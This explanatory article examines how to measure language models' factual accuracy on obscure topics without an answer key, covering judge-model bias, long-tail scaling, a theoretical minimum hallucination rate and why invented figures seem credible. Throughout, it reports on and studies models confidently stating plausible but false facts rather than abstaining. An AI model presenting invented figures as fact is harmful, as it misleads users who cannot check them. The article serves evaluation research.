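# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models on obscure topics without an answer key

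## What does it mean to measure accuracy without a reference?

Many people use large language models to look up facts. A model's factual accuracy is how often the facts it supplies are right. Evaluators normally measure this by asking the model questions and comparing its answers with a list of correct ones. Many subjects, usually those that few people have written about, have no such list readily available.

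A user asks a language model for the population of a little-known town at a past census, and the model replies "4,217". The figure is precise and plausible for a small town, but the user can't tell from the reply whether it is right.

Suppose the census office printed 3,862 in its volume for that year. That figure is a reference, or answer key: an answer established independently of the model, which an evaluator can use to grade the reply easily. "4,217" is wrong, and because the model presented it as fact, it is a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for such plausible falsehoods in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model could have replied "I don't know", which is called an abstention.

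Some researchers use "hallucination" for any departure from a text that the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this sense conflicts with the sense of a false claim about the world. The prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which contradicts the supplied text but is true. The user supplied no text with the census question, so only truth about the world counts there. "4,217" is a closed-book answer, meaning that the model produced it from what it learned in training, without search or documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this task to an exam that a student sits without notes.

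If we ask the model the same question about 100 such towns, and it gets 30 right, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 20, its accuracy is 30%, the correct answers divided by all the questions. A hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, though some authors divide by all questions instead.

Longer replies need to be graded in smaller pieces. If the model had written that the town had 4,217 inhabitants, that this was fewer than a decade earlier, and that the decline was due to the tannery closing, an evaluator would have three things to check. Each is an atomic claim, a short statement carrying one checkable piece of information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into atomic claims and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict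 on a sentence would often have been misleading. Splitting can also distort what the model wrote if the evaluator removes a hedge. Liu and colleagues warn that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims.

A reference also has to fit the question. The census office may have published different figures for the town and the wider parish, and the count ten years later would differ again. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, treats correctness as dependent on jurisdiction, time and definition, and tests how this affects the diagnosis of errors. Feng took nine models' wrong answers about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme whose rules vary by state, and looked for documented rules that matched them. The share attributed only to other states fell from 58.6% to 33.1% as the set of references grew. Some of that fall reflects coincidence, because a sizeable drop also appeared when Feng shuffled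 the answers across states. Even so, a "wrong" 4,217 might be the right figure for the parish, and an evaluator with only the town's figure could not tell. Min and colleagues grade each claim by whether a named source supports it, and do not assess whether the source is right.

### Three situations under one name

"Without a reference" can describe the world, the evaluator or the model, and the methods available differ in each case.

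In the hardest case, nobody has the answer. The enumerators may have counted the town together with its parish, so no separate figure ever existed. Liu and colleagues allow for this by labelling every claim true, false or unknown. In one of their examples, a model states that Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million people. They label the claim unknown because there is no way to determine whether it is true. The label also depends on the wording of the claim. If the census recorded no separate figure for the town, "The town had 4,217 inhabitants" would be unknown, but "the census recorded 4,217 inhabitants for the town" would be false.

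An evaluator without a reference can still catch some errors. If the whole parish had 2,900 people, the town did not have 4,217. An expert or a second model may find the number implausible, or the first model may give a different number when asked again. These checks can rule out an answer, but an answer that passes them may still be wrong. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, down to 500, and had language models screen candidate answers before people reviewed them. They call the screening procedures validators because the main aim is to discard false answers, not to prove right ones. They tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that does have an answer key. Researchers can measure the reliability of any reference-free method only on questions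 that have references, and must then assume that the result carries over to questions that don't.

Nie and colleagues concede that someone may have solved one of their questions elsewhere. In practice it is hard to tell an answer that does not exist from one the evaluator has not found, and most census questions probably have answers the evaluator has not found. For example, the printed volume may be in a regional archive, or the evaluator may have 10,000 towns to grade and only enough money to look up 200. In these cases a reference exists but the evaluator does not have it, so the remaining option is reference-free evaluation, which means judging an answer without a reference.

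Two prompts in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) show how removing the answer key changes the task of a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. With the first prompt, the judge sees the correct answer and rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the reply is with it. With the second, the judge sees no correct answer and rates, on the same scale, how truthful and non-misleading the reply is. If the question is about a town's population, a judge with the key only has to compare two numbers, such as 4,217 and 3,862, while a judge without it has to know the population and may have learned from much the same text as the model under test.

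Unlike in the parish case, the truth can be found with extra work. The evaluator can search for documents that contain the figure, or send someone to the archive to look up a random sample of towns and use the results to estimate the rest. Researchers also create this situation on purpose by hiding an answer key from a judge and then scoring the judge against it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) does this with solar-cell data.

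A closed-book test lacks references in a much weaker sense, because the model has no documents but the evaluator has the answer key. The evaluator can grade by matching text or by giving a judge both the key and the reply. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model with no source to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, but the record shows that Jon Fosse won. Whether the model has sources is separate from whether the evaluator does. For example, a model with web search may return a census figure that the evaluator cannot check.

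### One answer or the error rate of a set

A family historian wants to know whether 4,217 is right, while an archive considering offering the model to its readers wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and may not care about any particular town. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, compare this second kind of problem to characterising a haystack rather than finding the needle in it. They note that labelling every item and counting the labels usually gives a poorer estimate of the rate than methods that estimate it directly.

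A judge model can mislabel many answers and still count the correct ones accurately if its two kinds of error cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (false acceptance) and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 750 of 1,000 answers are correct, this judge passes 675 correct answers and 75 wrong ones. The total of 750 is exact, although the judge has mislabelled 150 answers. If the 1,000 answers are about obscure towns and only 200 are correct, it passes 180 correct answers and 240 wrong ones. Most of the answers it approves are then wrong, and the evaluator reports an accuracy of 42% when the true figure is 20%.

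In general, let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The expected share of answers marked correct is

θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

The right-hand term comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts. It grows as accuracy falls, so a lenient judge inflates a model's measured accuracy most on the subjects where the model is least accurate.

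Min and colleagues ran into the difference with real data. Their human annotators checked ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia and found 58.3% of the atomic claims supported. They then tried several automatic evaluators on the same biographies, two of which make the point:

| Evaluator, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia | Skill at spotting single unsupported claims (F1, higher is better) | Error in the overall rate (percentage points) |
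|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as judge | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, a small model, combined with a second statistical check | 70.5 | 0.4 |

F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that the evaluator flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. ChatGPT was more accurate on single claims, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so it overestimated the share of supported claims. The LLaMA evaluator made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. Random labels, which mark about 50% of claims as supported, came within 8.3 points of the true rate of 58.3%. On biographies from PerplexityAI, a system with web search that scored 71.5%, they were off by 21.5 points. A close estimate of the rate on one set of biographies is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell true claims from false ones.

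An evaluator who checks a random 200 of the 10,000 towns by hand can estimate the accuracy rate to within about seven percentage points, at 95% confidence, but still won't know which of the other 9,800 answers are wrong. Ranking several models against each other is another separate task. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that judges that performed well on individual answers did not always rank whole systems well.

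### Head, torso and tail

Researchers use a proxy for popularity, such as page views, to divide the subjects in a collection into the head (most popular), torso (middling) and tail (least popular). In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted the entries in a database by popularity and divided the list so that each group held a third of the total popularity. In the film database IMDb, where they measured popularity by users' votes, the head had 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the database. If an evaluator draws titles with equal probability, almost all of them will come from the tail, compared with a third if titles are drawn in proportion to their votes.

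The tail has no agreed definition outside such databases. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) distinguish rarity by language, culture, specialist field and period. The census town belongs to what they call the "Forgotten Past", historical knowledge with little presence online. They note that models do worse on places whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

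Obscure topics tend to lack references. When few people have written about a town, the model has little text to learn from and the evaluator has little to check against. Compilers of reference works also focus on topics that more people read about. Sun and colleagues observe that even the largest knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as linked entries, are sparse on less popular facts. Every tail question in the *Head-to-Tail* benchmark came from a database that already recorded an answer, and all 183 people in the human evaluation for *FActScore* had Wikipedia pages. These tests therefore cover only the better-documented part of the tail and probably understate how difficult the rest is.

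The link is a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. A census office may have carefully counted a village that nobody has mentioned since, whereas Homer is famous but no document establishes where he was born. Exceptions like the village are useful to evaluators because old registers and printed tables can supply sound references for subjects that the web barely covers.

An evaluator without an answer key can use several kinds of method. Human raters can score the answer, but their scores record how reliable it seems to them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from how reliable it is. A judge model can score the answer in the same way at much lower cost. The tested model's own signals, such as whether it repeats 4,217 when asked again, may show how confident it is in the answer. A search may find a document that contains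 the figure. Benchmarks measure the model on similar questions that have answer keys, and statistical methods use a small number of careful checks to estimate accuracy across the whole set.

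## Why do errors concentrate on rarely documented subjects?

A language model's training text may include thousands of documents that give a famous poet's birthplace, but at most one that gives a small town's census population. Researchers have measured how much this difference affects accuracy by counting documents, and have derived a minimum error rate from the facts that appear only once.

### Counting the training documents

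Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents related to each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard question sets. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough because these documents need not say that Dante was born there. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

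Accuracy still followed the counts closely. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The number of documents mentioning the question's subject, whether or not they also mentioned the answer, predicted accuracy less well. It did not predict accuracy at all when subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, so a rarely documented fact about a famous person can be as hard for a model as a fact about an unknown town.

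Human annotators who were given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the original model already did poorly on them. The drop somewhat overstates the effect, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by as much, which made the second model slightly worse overall. The experiment did not test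 whether adding documents about rare facts would raise accuracy.

Collecting more web text may not supply documents about rarely documented subjects. Document counts for TriviaQA questions were highly correlated across five corpora (0.87 to 0.97), which suggests that another corpus would mostly add text about subjects already covered.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimates how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rarely documented subjects. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and the estimates varied between models and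 question sets, so the figure is best taken as a rough sign that, on the 2022 trend, the required model would be far too large to build.

### What larger models changed

Later models make these errors on more obscure subjects than earlier models did. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts. In the Qwen3.5 family, the version with 2 billion parameters failed to give even one verified answer on 81% of questions, while the version with 397 billion failed on 8.5%. The larger version gave every verified answer on only 32% of questions.

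Li (2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have been catching up quickly with older large ones on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can learn to reason more efficiently but has to store a fact such as a founding date in full. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, answered 67% of questions in the second-hardest tier correctly. The best models reached 22–28% in the hardest tier, partly by lucky guessing. Some of the smooth rise with size comes from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions using a series of increasingly capable models and dropped those that a smaller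 model answered correctly and a larger one missed.

Even a large model is much less accurate on rare topics than on common ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. The paper estimates, from a curve fitted to 16 models, that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. That is much closer to the size of current models than 10¹⁸ parameters, but the task is also more forgiving, since a model can list whichever references it recalls best. On the same curve, making a model ten times larger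 raises the score about as much as moving to a topic with 1,600 times as many publications.

A large model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact. They counted the fact as stored if a model could usually supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed at the end of the passage. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage.

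| Gemini-3-Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without the passage, out of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall when the model reasons before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Most of the difference comes from recall. The comparison slightly overstates the role of recall, because a model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling a fact but had to pass only one of two tests to count as storing it. The rare facts here also come from Wikipedia, so they too are among the better-documented obscure facts.

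### A minimum error rate for facts without a pattern

Document counts explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that extends an earlier result in Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their explanation concerns pretraining, when a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text, before developers train it further to act as an assistant.

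Their main example is birthdays. A model that has learned the rules of spelling can spell a new word, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They call facts like this arbitrary. In their mathematical setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training text contains no errors, and either the correct answer or "I don't know" follows each question in it.

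A model can reliably get an arbitrary fact right only if it has seen it. The Good-Turing estimate uses the facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often a new statement will contain a fact the model has not seen. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being one of those 200, in which case the other 999 do not contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore be new about 20% of the time.

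If a pretrained model matches its training text, about 20% of the birthdays it states will be for unfamiliar people, the same share as in the text. It has no information about these dates, so it will get 364 out of 365 of them wrong, and nearly 20% of all its birthday statements will be false.

To prove this, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier. They mix true statements with an equal share of random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. For people the model has never seen, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it mislabels half of that 20%, or 10% of the whole. They show that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, so the error rate for generated text is at least about 20%.

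The full theorem has three corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities.

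With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the second term costs about half a percentage point and the third depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful minimum error rate. With 100 million, the minimum is very nearly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve, because Kalai and colleagues also construct such a model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

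The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts. The paper's introduction makes this easy to miss because it describes the case as one in which 20% of birthday facts appear once. If the text covers 20 people once and 80 people ten times each, 20% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 out of 820 statements, or 2.4%. The minimum error rate the theorem guarantees is therefore much lower than it would be at a singleton rate of 20%.

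Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple word-pair models trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. The theorem permits this lower error rate because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut false statements by up to 40%.

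### Where the argument stops

The theorem applies to a model that matches its training text, and a model can avoid the errors by not matching it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it abstains far more often than the text does, so its δ is large. Training after pretraining can also make a language model abstain more often, but developers have limited reason to push this far because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

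The minimum is also an average, weighted by how often each question comes up in the training text. Famous people come up often in that text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than the theorem's. An evaluator usually can't calculate the minimum, because the developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Even an evaluator who knew the singleton rate exactly could not use it to check an individual answer, such as a population of 4,217 for the town.

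The theorem does not cover some questions. If a question has only one possible wrong answer, as yes-or-no questions do, the term 2/E equals 2 and the minimum drops below zero. A town's population is also not entirely arbitrary, since the previous census narrows it down, though not to the exact figure.

The theorem also leaves part of the evidence unexplained. The errors it proves unavoidable are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, and the calibrated model in the proof remembers every birthday that appears even once. Real models don't remember every fact they have seen, since BLOOM's accuracy rises steadily between ten and 10,000 relevant documents. Limited memory is a likely reason. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves in an idealised setting that a model without room for all the facts that follow no pattern makes the best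 use of its memory by giving some false statements high confidence, even if the training data are perfect.

### Why the errors look right

A model learns what answers of a certain kind look like well before it learns individual answers. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's date and place of birth, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The models quickly learned how common each value was across the population. Their performance then stalled at the best possible level for guessing from those frequencies alone, and it stalled for longer when there were more people. The models began to connect names with values only after this plateau, and at the same point they began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

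Answers about a real but obscure person follow the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001).

| Chatbot | Title given | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
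| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

All three titles are wrong, but each is plausible for a computer science dissertation from that decade. ChatGPT also named the right university and was off by one year.

Very small models produce cruder inventions. Smith and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith for a first author in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. A larger model has learned the patterns in more detail, so its inventions fit the subject better. A model trained on many census tables has learned roughly how many people live in small towns, and 4,217 is within that range whether or not the model ever saw this town's population.

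## Why is a specific figure hard to check without a source?

A reader without the census volume can only compare 4,217 with what they already know about the town and similar towns. That comparison rarely exposes a false figure.

A specific figure is hard to check without a source because many nearby figures look just as plausible. If the reader knows only that a town had between 3,000 and 5,000 inhabitants, 2,001 whole numbers fit, and 2,000 of them are wrong. Models' wrong numbers tend to fall within such plausible ranges. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) examined 375 false answers to numerical questions and found that most had the same number of digits as the right answer. The answers came from HaluEval, a collection of false replies that ChatGPT wrote on instruction, so invented figures in ordinary use may differ somewhat.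 Journalists' mistakes are often cruder. Of 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, 79 concerned numbers, and 26 of those fixed a wrong order of magnitude or a wrong unit, such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons.

Studies of other wrong answers found a similar pattern. In the tests for *FactNet* (2026), GPT-4o got 34.2% of questions about dates and periods wrong. Of all wrong answers in those tests, 28% substituted another date, such as a person's date of death for their date of birth, and 24% gave a wrong value in the right unit. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) profiles 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 42.4% involved a wrong numerical threshold, while only 10.2% involved an invented attribution.

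If a model says the town had 4,217 inhabitants instead of 3,862, the error also contradicts almost nothing else a reader knows. Putting the town in the wrong country would conflict with the local language and the names of the neighbouring villages. To test how much such contradictions help, Iwamoto and colleagues changed names, dates, numbers and other words in newspaper articles and asked models to mark the errors without looking anything up. The models did best when the surrounding text contradicted the error and much worse when they needed outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 was right about 78.7% of the words it marked, but it found only 38.8% of the altered words, for an F1 score of 52%. On 147 real corrections, its F1 score was 16.9%.

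A reader can't calculate a small town's current population from the previous census, which only narrows it down. They can do a range check by considering whether a figure such as 4,217 is plausible for a small town. This would rule out 12 or four million, but nearly every figure a model is likely to invent would pass.

### How much does passing inspection tell the reader?

Checking whether a figure falls within a plausible range adds little evidence that it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows the populations of 30% of 1,000 obscure towns and invents the rest, and that 99% of right figures and 95% of wrong ones look plausible to a reader. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, a figure that looks plausible has about a 31% chance of being right, compared with 30% before the check.

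| | Looks plausible | Looks implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 297 | 3 | 300 |
| Wrong figure | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| All figures | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

The probability that a plausible figure is right is

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 31%

Finding a figure plausible raises the reader's confidence that it is correct by one percentage point. An implausible figure is much more informative, since 35 of the 38 such figures are wrong, but the reader identifies only 35 of the 700 wrong figures this way. An evaluator who counted every plausible figure as correct would report 96% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 30%.

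The value of the check depends on the ratio between the pass rates for right and wrong figures, here 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. For a figure that passes to be 90% likely to be right, that ratio would have to be 21, so the reader would have to reject about 95% of the wrong figures instead of 5%. If the reader knew enough local history to reject half of the wrong figures, still only 46% of those that passed would be right.

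The same plausibility check seems to work well on famous subjects. If the model knew the populations of 95% of large cities, just over 95% of its plausible figures would be right, almost entirely because it already knew them. A reader who finds that plausible figures for large cities are usually right may then trust the model's figures for small towns too.

The wording of a reply is little help in judging whether a figure is correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a reason for more doubt, but its absence is weak reassurance. Asking again may not help either. On one set of financial summaries, Pawar, Ramanayake and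 colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that the repeated answers all had the same meaning for 99% of the queries that produced hallucinations.

### Which numbers can a reader check without a source?

Some numbers have to agree with other numbers, or with a fixed limit. A reader can test these with arithmetic and general knowledge, as in these invented examples:

| Kind of check | Claim in the reply | Problem |
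|---|---|---|
| Sum | The town had 4,217 inhabitants, 2,050 male and 2,267 female | The parts add up to 4,317 |
| Order of dates | The mayor, born in 1874, took office in 1869 | He took office before he was born |
| Unit conversion | The town covers 12 square kilometres, or 7.5 square miles | 12 square kilometres is about 4.6 square miles; 7.5 is the conversion for lengths |
| Physical limit | The oldest resident died at 141 | No human being is known to have lived that long |

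Each check shows that something in the reply is wrong, but not always which part. In the first row, the total or either of the two parts could be wrong. Passing a check is weak evidence of accuracy, because invented figures can also be consistent with each other. If the model had written 2,167 for the female population, the parts would add up to 4,217, but all three figures could still be invented.

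Models can do some of this checking too. Iwamoto and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was relatively good at spotting wrong units and wrong orders of magnitude, even without help from the surrounding text. One of their examples is a record for the heaviest person, given as 635 g instead of 635 kg. Even a reader who doesn't know the record can see that this is impossible.

People often miss incorrect figures when they are not looking for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a model's answers about scholarly articles. The model cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. Anyone with the articles could have ruled out these citations by counting. The experts rarely noticed invented citation details, and one did so only because the model got the expert's own name wrong. When they later worked from a list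 of error types, five of them found invented citation information.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) suggests that such checks would find many errors. Among 400 real conversations with chatbots, hallucination rates were highest for number problems and questions about dates and times, both at 60%. Many number problems involve calculations that a reader could redo.

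A reader with many replies can also look for figures that recur too often. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on financial writing and asked it to summarise company texts. When a text contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented a sum of money 0.8% of the time, and the further-trained versions did so 90–100% of the time. Repeated figures such as "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in up to 37–50% of the trained models' summaries, whatever the company. A single summary of this kind looks normal, but a reader who sees the same sum for several unrelated companies has good reason to distrust it. The models were small and were summarising a supplied text rather than answering from memory, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a leading chatbot invents a population.

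Li and Liu also found that extra training on arithmetic and financial questions did not reduce how often the model invented sums. Across all the texts, the version with this training invented sums in 90.8% of summaries, compared with 82.5% for the version trained only on the style of financial writing.

### Why precise figures seem credible

People tend to treat a precise number as a sign that the speaker knows the answer, which is usually reasonable when the speaker is human. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them were more confident.

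A model can give a precise answer even when it has not learned the details. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so these three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

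Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between those dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The students took practically the same length of time as a more exact estimate when it was given in smaller units. In further experiments, the effect disappeared when participants had reason to think that the speaker lacked the relevant knowledge or was untrustworthy.

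In another experiment, Zhang and Schwarz (2013, *The power of precise numbers*) compared human and computer sources. They told 112 people the price of a DVD drive and asked them to estimate what the retailer had paid for it.

| Source of the price | Estimated cost below a price of $30 | Estimated cost below a price of $29.75 | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 | 0.82 |
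| Computer program averaging three shops' prices | $7.60 | $8.10 | 0.1 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. A precise price pulled estimates closer to it when it came from the retailer, but not when it came from the program. The groups had fewer than 30 people each, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

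Later evidence suggests that precise figures from a chatbot are more persuasive, unlike those from that program. Across five studies in *When do you trust AI?* (2021), Kim et al. found that people rated information from an AI system more highly when its numbers were precise, partly because they trusted it more. The effect depended on how accurate the AI was. The results may differ because participants in the earlier experiment believed that the program was simply averaging prices, so they had no reason to see extra digits as a sign of better information. Neither paper tested people asking a chatbot about an obscure fact.

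Precision also affects whose advice people take. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer had volunteers play a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience. The volunteers preferred advisers who had offered figures like $63 to those who had offered ones like $60, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect, though less reliably. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. Students read a summary of a trial in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant and a defence witness said someone else had done it. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in the other, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution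 witness admitted she could not remember the items, 47% of the students voted to convict after the vague version and 6% after the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no significant effect.

Bell also reports that four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty. A user asking about an obscure town may be in a similar position to the students who heard the witness's admission, since the model supplies a detail and nobody else does. Detail may also be a poor guide to what a witness knows. In a 1981 study that Bell cites, people who correctly identified a culprit remembered minor details less accurately than others did.

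### What counts as a correct figure?

An evaluator has to decide how much error to allow before grading any number. If the true figure is 3,862, an answer of 4,217 is 355 too high, an error of 9.2%. It fails under a tolerance of 5% and passes under one of 10%. A 10% tolerance might suit someone comparing the sizes of towns, but not a historian copying the census. A loose tolerance also rewards guessing. A model that picked a whole number at random between 3,000 and 5,000 would land within 1% of 3,862 about 4% of the time, and within 10% about 39% of the time. Tolerances for dates have to be in days or years, because a percentage makes no sense for a calendar year: 1% of 1890 is nearly 19 years.

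Graders also disagree on whether to accept a rounded figure that is true, such as "about 3,900" for a town of 3,862 people. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, in million British thermal units per short ton. They grade 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and a partially correct answer does not count towards accuracy. By contrast, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instructs its judge model to accept an answer that is more or less specific than the reference, provided that it still answers the question. A model that usually rounds could therefore get quite different accuracy scores from the two methods.

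A question about population also has to specify the year, the boundary (town or parish) and the definition, such as whether people who were away on census night count. Jackson and colleagues removed a question about a copper mine's yearly output at full capacity as too ambiguous, even though it specified the price of copper.

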